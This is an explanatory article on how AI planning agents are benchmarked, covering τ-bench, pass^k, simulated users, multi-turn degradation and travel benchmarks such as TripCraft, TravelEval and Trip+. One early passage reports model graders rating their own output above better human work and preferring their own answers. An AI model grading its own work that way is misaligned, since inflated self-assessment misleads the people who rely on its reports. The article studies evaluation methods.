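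In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Because these figures include ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals will score above 50%. If 20% of comparisons are ties, it will win 40%, lose 40% and score 60%.

Experts do not always agree either. Two GDPval graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and an automated grader matched the human verdicts almost as often, 66% of the time. Professional judgment is a better guide to whether work is usable than a stranger's quick vote, but a single expert's verdict is still noisy.

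GDPval's tasks also come with prepared instructions and reference files, so a model does not have to find out what the client wants. A model that matches one professional's version may still fall short of an employer's standard, since the professional's version may have faults too.

In November 2026, staff at the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against what they would expect from an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

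Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on the hand-graded work Fable averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

The tasks come from a single organisation, so the 17-point gap may not apply to other kinds of work, and it doesn't automatically apply to planning holidays. But Epoch's staff knew what the work was for and would have had to use the results, so they had good reason to judge more than the presentation. The models were worse graders than the staff because they rated their own output above better human work. Arena found a similar bias in September 2026, when model judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did.

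A travel benchmark could copy Epoch's approach by having travel agents grade each itinerary by the standard they would apply before sending it to a client. That would be slow and expensive, and the agents could only guess what this family enjoys, because they couldn't ask as they would with a real client.

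## Testing a conversation with a simulated user

A test of a planner that can ask the Lisbon family questions needs somebody to answer them. A tester could record a family talking to a good travel agent and play the family's lines back to each AI system, but this works only until the system asks a different question from the agent's. If the agent asked for the dates, but the system asks whether the 3,000 euros include flights, the next recorded line, "We leave on 3 June", doesn't answer it. The tester can still show a system the first half of the recording and grade its next message, but can't find out how the conversation would have continued after the system's own questions.

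Most tests of conversation therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person making the request. For the Lisbon family, the test's designer would have to settle four things:

- **A hidden goal.** The budget includes flights, and the 4-year-old naps after lunch.
- **Rules for what to reveal.** The simulated parent mentions the budget at once but the nap only if the agent asks about the children's routine.
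- **A stopping rule.** The conversation ends when the parent accepts a plan, or after 20 messages.
- **A score.** A program checks the final bookings, or a model judge reads the whole dialogue.

### τ-bench and the airline desk

*τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this design for customer service at a shop and an airline. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change the database, and a policy document with the airline's rules on baggage, refunds and changes. GPT-4 plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees.

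In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent should refuse the change and offer instead to cancel the booking and make a new one. When the customer has finished, the simulator sends a stop marker, and a program compares the database with a stored correct version. The program also checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. The run fails if either check fails.

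In τ-bench, the conversation can take any course, but the database must end up in exactly one state. To make that fair, the team rewrote each customer's instruction until it allowed only one outcome. Each task therefore has a fixed answer, much as in NATURAL PLAN, and the difficulty lies in finding out what the customer wants and applying the rules. "Book us a nice hotel near the castle" could not be a τ-bench task, because several bookings would satisfy it.

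GPT-4o did best in 2024, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Removing the policy document cut its airline score by about two thirds, to 10.8%, but its shop score by only 4.4 points, since the shop's rules are closer to common sense. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran newer models on the airline tasks in a single general-purpose harness. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54.0% and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 30.0%. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

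Several later benchmarks build on the design. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gives tools to the customer as well as the agent. In its telecoms tasks, the agent guides a customer who also acts on the shared system. The customer's tools and what the customer can observe limit what the simulator can make up. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which varies the customers' personalities; 60 of its 218 tasks are airline tasks. *J-tau* (2026) is a Japanese version, and *T1-Bench* (2026) tests searching, booking, changing and cancelling across several kinds of service.

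### The chance of succeeding every time

An airline needs an agent that handles the same cancellation correctly for every customer. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The simulated customer words things differently in each run, so the repeats also test whether the agent copes with different phrasing. For *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate for a task is C(*c*,*k*) ÷ C(*n*,*k*). Kelly and colleagues apply this formula to four tries out of six.

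The result depends on how an agent's failures are spread over the tasks. All three agents below have an average success rate of 80%:

| Agent | pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 0.8⁴ = 41% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 60% of the time on the rest | (1 + 0.6⁴) ÷ 2 = 56% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of the tasks, and never on the rest | 80% |

The last agent would be the easiest to use, because the airline could route the kinds of request it can't handle to staff. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the first agent, pass@4 is 99.8%. That is useful for a programmer who can test four drafts and keep one that works, but an airline's agent gets only one attempt at cancelling a customer's flight.

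GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. With the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have scored about 2%, so its successes must have been concentrated in tasks it could do fairly reliably.

### Preferences that the traveller only hints at

The customers in τ-bench know what they want and mostly say so. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes finding out the traveller's wishes the main task. Each scenario combines two or more parts of a trip, such as a flight and a hotel, with two to four hidden preferences for each part. The simulated traveller starts by giving only the basic trip details and what to book.

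The simulated user only hints at its preferences. It does so when the agent asks about the relevant subject, or unprompted if the conversation has made no progress for a set number of turns. For example, a traveller who prefers direct flights might say that their schedule is always packed and that they like to keep time in transit short. The team wrote 902 such hints for 82 preferences.

The agent then searches a prepared list of options. Ten of them break at least one preference, five are incomplete or irrelevant, and a few fit. The agent earns 1 point for choosing the cheapest option that fits, 0.8 for any other that fits, and nothing for the rest. Its score is the average over the parts of the trip, so an agent that finds the best flight but an unsuitable hotel scores 0.5.

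| Model | Score, one choice per part | Preferences revealed | Score, several choices allowed | Preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27.3% | 0.710 | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 29.7% | 0.673 | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.307 | 34.3% | 0.612 | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.159 | 19.9% | 0.234 | 26.0% |

When the agent can name several options, it gets credit for the best one. GPT-4o's score more than doubled under this rule even though it learned much less about the traveller, so most of the gain must have come from covering more of the list. The single-choice score is the better measure, but guessing affects it too. A random pick from the list would fit roughly one time in five, and Llama 3.1 8B found a fitting option for 17.1% of the parts.

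Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most user preferences but still came third, so asking good questions and using the answers are partly separate skills. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because many models repeated themselves or drifted off the subject. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may score much higher.

UserBench's traveller is also easier to plan for than most real ones. It never changes its mind, contradicts itself or forgets a preference, and one of the listed hotels is always right. A real parent might call a pool essential and then book a hotel without one because it is closer to the tram.

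### Real requests to a map service

TravelBench, whose stored tool responses came up earlier, starts from what people actually asked. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* reports that the team took requests from four months of logs at Amap, Alibaba's map service, in 2025. Planning a holiday is only one of the needs they cover. Others include finding places, comparing options and working out a route. The benchmark has three parts:

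- 500 single-turn requests, which the agent should handle without asking anything
- 500 multi-turn requests, for which it can question a simulated user
- 100 unsolvable requests, which it should decline

To separate the first two groups, the team ran each solvable request six times, three with GPT-5.1 and three with Gemini 3 Flash. They labeled a request single-turn if the model asked no follow-up question in at least four runs, and multi-turn if it asked one in all six. This is a practical way to sort thousands of requests, but the result depends on how two models behave. A request that both models answered without asking anything counts as single-turn even if a good travel agent would have checked something first.

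For the multi-turn requests, GPT-4.1 plays the user based on a profile that the agent can't see. The profile's preferences come from real users, with identifying details removed. A language model invented other attributes, such as family structure.

No stored answer exists for most of these requests, so Gemini 3 Flash grades the whole dialogue from 1 to 5. It grades planning, use of information and presentation, plus the quality of the questions in multi-turn tasks. The final score for a conversation is:

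score = (average grade − 1) ÷ 4 × (check ÷ 5) × (1 − share of faulty tool calls)

As a check, the model reviews whether the first grading was too generous and gives a second grade from 1 to 5. Suppose an agent first receives grades of 5, 4, 4 and 3. The average is 4, which is three of the four steps from 1 to 5, or 75%. A check grade of 5 multiplies this by 1, and one faulty tool call in ten multiplies it by 0.9, so the final score is 75% × 1 × 0.9 = 67.5%. The check lowered only 3.3% of a sample of 1,500 scores, mostly where the first grading had missed invented information.

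On multi-turn tasks, the judge's grades differed from people's by an average of 0.52 points on a five-point scale, and people's grades differed from one another's by 0.48. The judge's grades are therefore about as close to a person's as another person's would be, though half a point is a noticeable difference.

| Model | Multi-turn | Single-turn | Unsolvable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
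| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.8 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi-K2-0925 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 65.4 |

The overall score gives the three parts equal weight, so one unsolvable request counts as much as five of the others. If every request counted equally, DeepSeek-V3.2 would move from fourth place to first with about 80, ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking with 74. The separate columns are more useful for choosing a travel assistant, because they show that DeepSeek-V3.2 did best at helping people but tried to help with nearly half of the requests it should have declined.

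A request belongs in the unsolvable part if no tool can handle it, if it lacks necessary context or if it has no clear purpose. The agent passes only if its first reply contains a set label meaning "unsolved". An agent that asks for the missing context therefore fails, although most travellers would prefer the question to a refusal. TREK's infeasible trips are a cleaner test because the agent has to name the cause, and a program can prove that cause.

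A request was included in this part only if three models agreed that it was unsolvable. One of them was the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, yet as an agent it declined only 51.7% of these requests. It could apparently recognise an impossible request when that was its only task, but often missed the problem when assisting a user.

### The same request in pieces

DeepSeek-R1 scored 41 points lower on multi-turn requests than on single-turn ones. The two groups contain different requests, and the multi-turn ones tend to need more tool calls, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model handles conversation badly. To isolate the effect of conversation, a test has to use the same requests in both formats.

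Laban, Hayashi and their colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. They split each instruction into pieces, starting with the general aim. For the Lisbon trip, the first piece might be "Plan five days in Lisbon", followed by the budget, the children's ages and the nap. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best suited the conversation. The team ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

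On average, scores were 39% lower when the request arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. Scores dropped even though a model could try an answer at every turn of the conversation and succeeded if any attempt was correct. Rewording didn't cause the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

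Most of the loss was in consistency. The team ran every instruction ten times. The score at the 90th percentile of those runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more from one conversation to the next.

Laban and Hayashi attribute this partly to models answering too early. A model that knows only "five days in Lisbon" may assume the rest, write a complete itinerary and then patch it as the user adds details. If the first draft put the family in a hotel at the top of a steep hill, the final plan may still include that hotel after the parent mentions a wheelchair. The models also wrote long replies, which introduced more assumptions, and gave too little weight to what the user had said in the middle of the conversation.

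On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the request was split across several messages. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the average to 76.6, but giving the same facts in a fresh conversation raised it to 90.9. The last message contains all the necessary information in both cases, so the 14-point difference comes from the earlier conversation. A traveller whose planning session has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new one with all the requirements in the first message.

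Newer models still have the problem, though to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%. On Python programming, some lost only 10% to 20%. In September 2026, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* found losses of 13.7 to 22.4 points in five models, and the models that scored best on complete requests did not always lose the least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that performance also dropped when models could look up information, with every retrieval method it tested, and that a stronger model could lose its whole advantage over a weaker one.

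These experiments used arithmetic, code and document tasks, so the size of the drop may be different in travel planning. The cause seems likely to apply there too, because travellers rarely state everything at once and planners can easily produce a full itinerary too soon.

### Simulated customers and real ones

All of these results depend on a language model behaving enough like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so any difference came from the customer.

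| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed a name and postcode with no other words, gave other details only when the agent asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns.

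The person and the simulated customer also reacted differently when something went wrong. In an airline task about adding bags to a trip from New York to Chicago, the agent had the wrong reservation, and the person bluntly repeated that it was wrong. The simulated customer had a similar mix-up, but apologised for not knowing the right number and told the agent to add three bags to the other trip anyway.

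Such a customer is easier to serve. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, and most simulated users gave it a higher score than people did. A stronger model isn't necessarily a more realistic customer. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, scoring 76.0 to GPT-5's 72.4. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

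Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with a simulated customer can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks to cover the full range of difficulty, and used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. On the hardest group of tasks, the agent had failed every run with the simulated customer, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. These errors partly cancel out in the average over the six difficulty levels, which was 50% by design in simulation and 45.2% with people. Comparing only the averages would therefore have made the simulator look quite accurate.

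Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because the team used only five runs to sort them. A task with a true success rate of 31% would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time. Chance could therefore make a few moderately hard tasks look impossible, but it can't explain why people did worse than the simulator on the easier ones.

The same study found that the agent succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. The simulated customer also imitated speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately, with an average error of 20.3 points across the difficulty levels, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A benchmark with one standard simulated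 traveller would miss such differences.

Real customers also make different mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, the agent was at fault in 48.9% of the failures and the customer in 40.0%. With real customers, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer, who misunderstood something or skipped part of the task, in 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's use of tools and might neglect its ability to notice that a customer is confused.

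### When the simulator spoils the test

Simulated users can also break their instructions. J-tau used GPT-5.6 Sol to review simulated conversations for such errors. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the simulated customer eventually chosen made at least one error in 62.8% of conversations and an error serious enough to affect the result in 23.9%. The rejected alternative, a Qwen3.5 model, made serious errors in 50.0%.

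Rates like these are especially damaging to pass^k. If serious errors occurred independently in 23.9% of runs and always turned a success into a failure, a perfect agent would have a pass^4 of only 0.761⁴, or 34%. Laban and Hayashi found errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations they inspected, but their simulator had an easier task, since it only had to choose and rephrase the next piece of a request. Designers may have to make simulated users less realistic to get reliable scores.

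The score can differ from the customer's judgment. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful. They judged a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of these differences come from flaws in τ-bench, since earlier audits found errors in its tasks and a customer may be happy with an outcome other than the stored one. But people playing a customer don't see the airline's policy and could be delighted with a refund that the agent wasn't allowed to give, so their satisfaction can't replace the check on the database.

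Replacing people's ratings with a model's would not solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the same conversations higher than people did, and for overall performance the gap was 18% of the scale. Benchmarks in which a simulated traveller also scores the finished plan may overrate quality in the same way.

### Rankings and repairs

An easy simulated customer may raise some agents' scores more than others, which would harm a leaderboard more than an equal increase for every agent. Suppose one agent acts on whatever it hears, while another double-checks unclear details. The first might score 76% with simulated users and 58% with people, and the second 72% and 66%, so testing with simulated users would rank the worse agent first.

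No one has yet shown how often this happens on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues had people talk only to GPT-5.2, and Seshadri and colleagues used only GPT-4o, so neither study can compare a human ranking of agents with a simulated one. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tests its simulators against 483 human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, which also involve only GPT-5.2. Still, the choice of simulator clearly affects scores. Changing only the customer's model moved GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. That change is larger than the spread among the top four models in TravelBench, which are within four points of one another with GPT-4.1 playing the user for all of them.

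The easiest fix is to tell the simulator to act more like a person, but the results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite and put less information into its first messages, as intended, but it also became too uncertain, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups the simulator represented worst.

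A more ambitious approach is to train the simulated user on real users' messages. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants do substantially worse with simulators trained this way, and treats this as evidence that cooperative simulators had been hiding weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, including one trained this way, and found that agents did worse with them than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following a complicated role. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A lower score therefore does not by itself show that a simulated user is realistic, because an incoherent user is also hard to serve.

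A newer approach gives the simulator an instruction for every turn. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out one of six actions on request, such as supplying a detail, correcting the assistant or accepting an answer. It performed the requested action in 86.6% of turns, compared with 62.3% for the best existing specialised simulator and 77.3% for GPT-4o with the same instructions. A travel benchmark could use this method to test every agent with a simulated parent who objects to the first hotel. The method can't determine how often real parents object, so that figure has to come from elsewhere.

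Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The benchmark's developers should then report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. For the Lisbon request, some real parents would talk to at least the leading agents, including parents who write very short messages and forget to mention the nap.

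## Scoring how well a plan suits a particular traveller

A planner may ask the right questions, learn about the nap and the flights, and still produce a trip that the Lisbon family would find tiring or dull. A benchmark therefore needs to measure how well the finished plan suits the travellers.

Researchers have tried formulas for things like pace and mealtimes, comparisons with itineraries from travel agencies, and simulations that go through the trip hour by hour. All of these need a record of what the traveller wants, and most of those records come from someone else.

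### Formulas for meals, pace and place names

*TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) uses formulas to score plans for trips in 140 American cities. Each of its 1,000 requests includes a short profile of the traveller's type (laid-back or adventurous), purpose, spending habits and favourite surroundings, such as beaches or mountains. The planner must list every stop with its start and end times. Five formulas then score the meals, the visits, access to public transport, the match with the profile and the order of the stops.

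The norms behind the formulas come from reference plans by 25 graduate students, most of them in their early twenties. In their three-day plans, the midpoint of dinner is 20:44 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.31 hours. If a meal has the usual length, its score is roughly:

meal score = e^(−z²/2), where z = hours from the usual midpoint ÷ standard deviation

The Lisbon family might have dinner from 18:00 to 19:15. The midpoint is 2.1 hours early, so z is 1.61 and the score is 0.27, although this is a sensible time for a 4-year-old to eat. The instructions to agents in another benchmark, *Trip+*, recommend dinner between 17:00 and 20:00, which rules out the students' usual time.

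For visits, the formula combines their length with the number of attractions:

visit score = e^(−(d − μ)²/2σ²) × λⁿe^(−λ)/n!

Here *d* is the length of the visit, μ the expected length for that kind of attraction, σ its usual spread, *n* the number of attractions and λ the expected number. For a laid-back traveller on a three-day trip, λ is 1.24. One attraction visited for exactly the expected length scores 0.36, and three such attractions score 0.09 each. The formula therefore penalises a rushed day, as intended, but even an ideal plan scores far below 1. The published averages, between 0.006 and 0.023, are useful only for comparing plans for similar trips.

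The profile match is the weakest of the five measures. An older language model, BERT, converts phrases from the profile and place names into lists of numbers, and the formula measures how similar the lists are. Because only the names of the places are used, a crowded bar called "Quiet Garden" could score higher for a laid-back traveller than a peaceful park whose name doesn't suggest quiet. All the published averages are between 0.46 and 0.53. The small model Phi-4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o for every trip length, even though none of its plans met all the constraints.

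The transport score has a similar problem. A hotel 2.5 km from the nearest transit stop still earns 0.75, although that is a long walk with a 4-year-old. The score for the order of places visited counts the changes needed to turn the plan's sequence into the student's, so it again treats a single plan as the reference answer.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also gave the models the norms. GPT-4o's meal score on seven-day trips rose from 0.61 to 0.80, but the share of its three-day plans that met every constraint fell from 3.5% to 1.7%. GPT-4o can therefore follow a timetable, but this helps only travellers who like that timetable. The team notes that anyone can recalculate the norms from a different set of plans. A benchmark for families could use plans written by parents of young children.

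### Comparison with a travel agency's itinerary

Itineraries by experienced human planners can serve as a standard for qualities that are hard to put into a formula. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 4,000 highly rated itineraries for 40 Chinese cities from online travel agencies and used 703 of them to test language models.

For each request, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score the model's plan and the agency's itinerary from 1 to 5. They score each pair twice, with the order swapped, to reduce position bias. A separate reward model, trained on pairs of itineraries, also chooses the better plan. The main result is the share of generated plans that meet every basic constraint and beat the agency's itinerary according to either method.

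| Planner | Meets all constraints | Beats the real plan (model judges) | Beats the real plan (reward model) | Meets all constraints and beats the real plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.4% | 22.5% | 20.8% | 7.8% |
| o1-mini | 18.3% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 9.4% |
| Step-by-step workflow with GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 15.8% | 11.8% | 16.2% |

The workflow, which chooses transport, attractions, restaurants and hotels in separate steps, met the constraints about three times as often as GPT-4o. Its plans were no more likely than GPT-4o's to beat the real ones, so meeting constraints and scoring well with the judges seem to be largely separate abilities. The judging methods also give conflicting rankings, because the model judges rate o1-mini well above GPT-4o while the reward model rates GPT-4o higher.

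The real itineraries have a built-in advantage, because a language model wrote each request by describing the itinerary. If the agency's trip included seafood and a river cruise, the request would probably mention them. A plan without a cruise might please the same customer, but it would fit the request less well. The reward model adds to this advantage because it was trained to score the itinerary that each request came from higher than one for a similar trip between the same cities.

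A human check suggests an error in the opposite direction. The team had people rank 100 generated plans, and the published percentages are consistent with people considering 21 of them good enough. The combined judges accepted 19 of these and 12 others, which would raise the success rate from 21% to 31%. It is unclear which error is larger, so the figures of 7.5% to 16.2% in the last column are rough estimates.

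The distances between stops are firmer evidence that the agencies planned better. Successive stops were on average 7.3 km apart in a straight line in the real itineraries and more than 17 km apart in the models' plans, even though the models' lists of options included every place in the real itinerary. These models are old, and current ones may plan better routes.

### Replaying the trip

In *TravelEval*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that carries out the whole plan in order. This shows what happens when one delay causes another, which a formula for a single meal or a comparison of two texts can't show. The program takes one of 1,150 requests, the plan and a sandbox covering ten Chinese cities, and returns 22 measures in six groups: accuracy, compliance, time, space, economy and usefulness to the traveller.

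The program gets road distances from a map service and estimates the queue at each attraction:

queue = usual wait for that kind of attraction × adjustment for the date × adjustment for the time of day

Suppose the usual wait at a castle is 20 minutes, and that weekends multiply it by 1.5 and late mornings by 1.4. On a late weekend morning, the family would queue for 42 minutes. If the plan allows an hour for the castle, they have 18 minutes to see it, or 30% of the allotted time.

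Chen and colleagues based their norms for pace on the median number of attractions per day in online travel diaries, with separate medians for slow trips, family trips, regular trips and "special forces" trips, which pack as much as possible into each day. These norms reflect what travellers reported doing, so they are a better starting point than the plans of 25 students, but families with toddlers and families with teenagers share one median. Some of the time measures also give higher scores to plans with more of the day spent at attractions, so allowing time for the 4-year-old's nap would lower a plan's score.

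The replay shows a trade-off between usefulness and staying within budget. The team wrote one simple program to maximise the traveller's enjoyment and another to obey the budget and opening hours. The first scored higher on usefulness but stayed within budget on 62.7% of requests, compared with 92.2% for the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best language model overall, stayed within budget on 31.1%. Qi and colleagues object that TravelEval's scores are not exactly reproducible, which matters when two systems have similar scores.

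In *Plan Your Travel and Travel with Your Plan*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) have a language model play the traveller. Their benchmark, Travel-Sim, combines 16 types of traveller with seven Chinese cities to make 112 trips. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the traveller's profile and the plan, then chooses whether to travel, rest, eat or see a sight next. After each step, the simulation updates the time, the place, the money spent and the traveller's remaining stamina. It bases what happens at the sights on travel blogs.

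In one simulated trip, an elderly couple arrives in Beijing after a long train journey and spends the afternoon at Shichahai, a lakeside district. Their plan includes dinner at a lamb hot pot restaurant at 18:00, but they are too tired and return to the hotel. The dinner might have passed TravelPlanner's checks, because the problem comes from the morning's train journey.

Travel-Sim produces two main scores from the simulation. Feasibility measures how closely the simulated trip follows the plan, so skipping a planned dinner lowers it. The model playing the traveller rates experience, interest, arrangement, stamina and cost after each place, each day and the whole trip, and personal fit combines these ratings. The team reports 92% consistency between the personal-fit scores and human evaluation.

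The stamina rules for each type of traveller are the team's assumptions, and the simulation leaves out events such as bad weather. Using one model to simulate every traveller also risks biasing the scores. A small model trained to imitate Gemini's plans scored 84.2 out of 100 for personal fit, with Gemini as the judge. Pombal and colleagues found that many judge models give higher scores to their own model family, so part of that score may come from a shared style.

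### Trip+ and its changing traveller

The most complete attempt so far, *Trip+* from June 2026, combines rules, a simulated traveller and a conversation in which the request changes. It has 153 conversations with a total of 570 user turns, based on 11 traveller profiles and a sandbox of 40 Chinese cities. The agent can see the traveller's profile, which may mention children, walking limits, a preferred pace or favourite activities, and can search the sandbox with 11 tools.

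The conversations come in four types. In some, the traveller's needs change, for example because another person joins the trip. In others, the request is unclear or contradictory. Some require a new plan because of something outside the traveller's control, such as rain or a closure. The longest conversations have five turns and mix several of these problems.

Behind each turn is a hidden state that the agent never sees. It records the right kind of response, the hard constraints, the soft preferences from the profile and any relevant conditions such as weather. The benchmark updates each list in the same way:

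current list = (previous list + new items) − cancelled items

Suppose the Lisbon parents ask for a relaxed trip under 3,000 euros, then add a visit to the aquarium on day three, and finally raise the budget to 3,300. After the third message, the hidden state contains the relaxed pace, the aquarium visit and the new budget. The agent has to return a complete revised plan that meets all three.

Before scoring the plan, the program checks whether the agent should have planned, asked a question or refused. "Change the restaurant" calls for a question if the user hasn't said which day or meal. Refusal is right only if the constraints are clear, the user has allowed a direct refusal and the data prove that no solution exists. An agent that chooses the wrong response gets no itinerary score for that turn. If it correctly returns a plan, the benchmark calculates these scores, all from 0 to 1:

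| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Average pass rate for completeness, real places and transport, and workable times and costs |
| Hard constraints | Share of the current requirements that the plan meets |
| Soft preferences | 1, 0.5 or 0 for each rule, averaged within four groups and then across the groups |
| Simulated experience | (average rating from 1 to 5 − 1) ÷ 4 |

Two more scores measure how well the plan follows the conversation. Request fulfilment is the share of the latest requested changes that the plan includes, and intent preservation is the share of earlier conditions still in force that it meets.

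The rules for soft preferences are quite specific. For a traveller who wants a relaxed pace, they include:

| Check | Scores 1 | Scores 0.5 | Scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most attractions in one day | 3 or fewer | 4 | 5 or more |
| Longest day | Up to 10 hours | 10 to 12 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Earliest start | 08:00 or later | 07:00 to 08:00 | Before 07:00 |
| Latest finish | By 21:00 | 21:00 to 22:00 | After 22:00 |
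| Rest break | Included | Missing on a lighter day | Missing on a day with 5 or more attractions |

For the simulated experience, four language models each play the traveller and go through the last plan of each conversation one activity at a time. They rate physical comfort, comfort with the surroundings (such as heat or crowds), the schedule, the budget and the match with the traveller's preferences, skipping any of these they have no evidence for. The final score is the median of the four models' scores.

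### Feasible plans, mediocre holidays

The team tested 18 models, including these four:

| Model | Feasibility | Hard constraints | Soft preferences | Simulated experience | Intent preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

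The best feasibility score is 0.88, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best simulated-experience score is 0.52, from GPT-5.4. The two scores measure different things: feasibility is the share of checks passed, while simulated experience is based on an average rating. A score of 0.52 corresponds to an average of 3.07 out of 5, and the judges' instructions define a 3 as "acceptable with visible tradeoffs". The simulated travellers therefore found these holidays mediocre, which is a milder result than 48% of the holidays failing.

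The simulated-experience score also barely separates the models. All 18 score between 0.48 and 0.52, a range of 0.17 points on the five-point scale. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the lowest feasibility but ranks fourth for experience, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is possible because the judges' instructions leave facts, prices and routes to the other checks. The experience score is therefore meaningful only alongside feasibility, since a traveller can't follow a plan that includes a closed attraction.

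Pace was the most consistent problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.39 for comfort and pace, and 99% of its valid plans had a pace-related burden, such as a crowded schedule, too little rest or a tight connection. The simulated travellers reported fatigue in 97% of the plans.

A figure of 99% is easier to reach than it sounds because a plan counts if it has just one problem. The score of 0.39 gives partial credit, so it is better evidence that the problem is serious. Trip+ does not compare these plans with ones by human travel agents, who might also break some of the rules.

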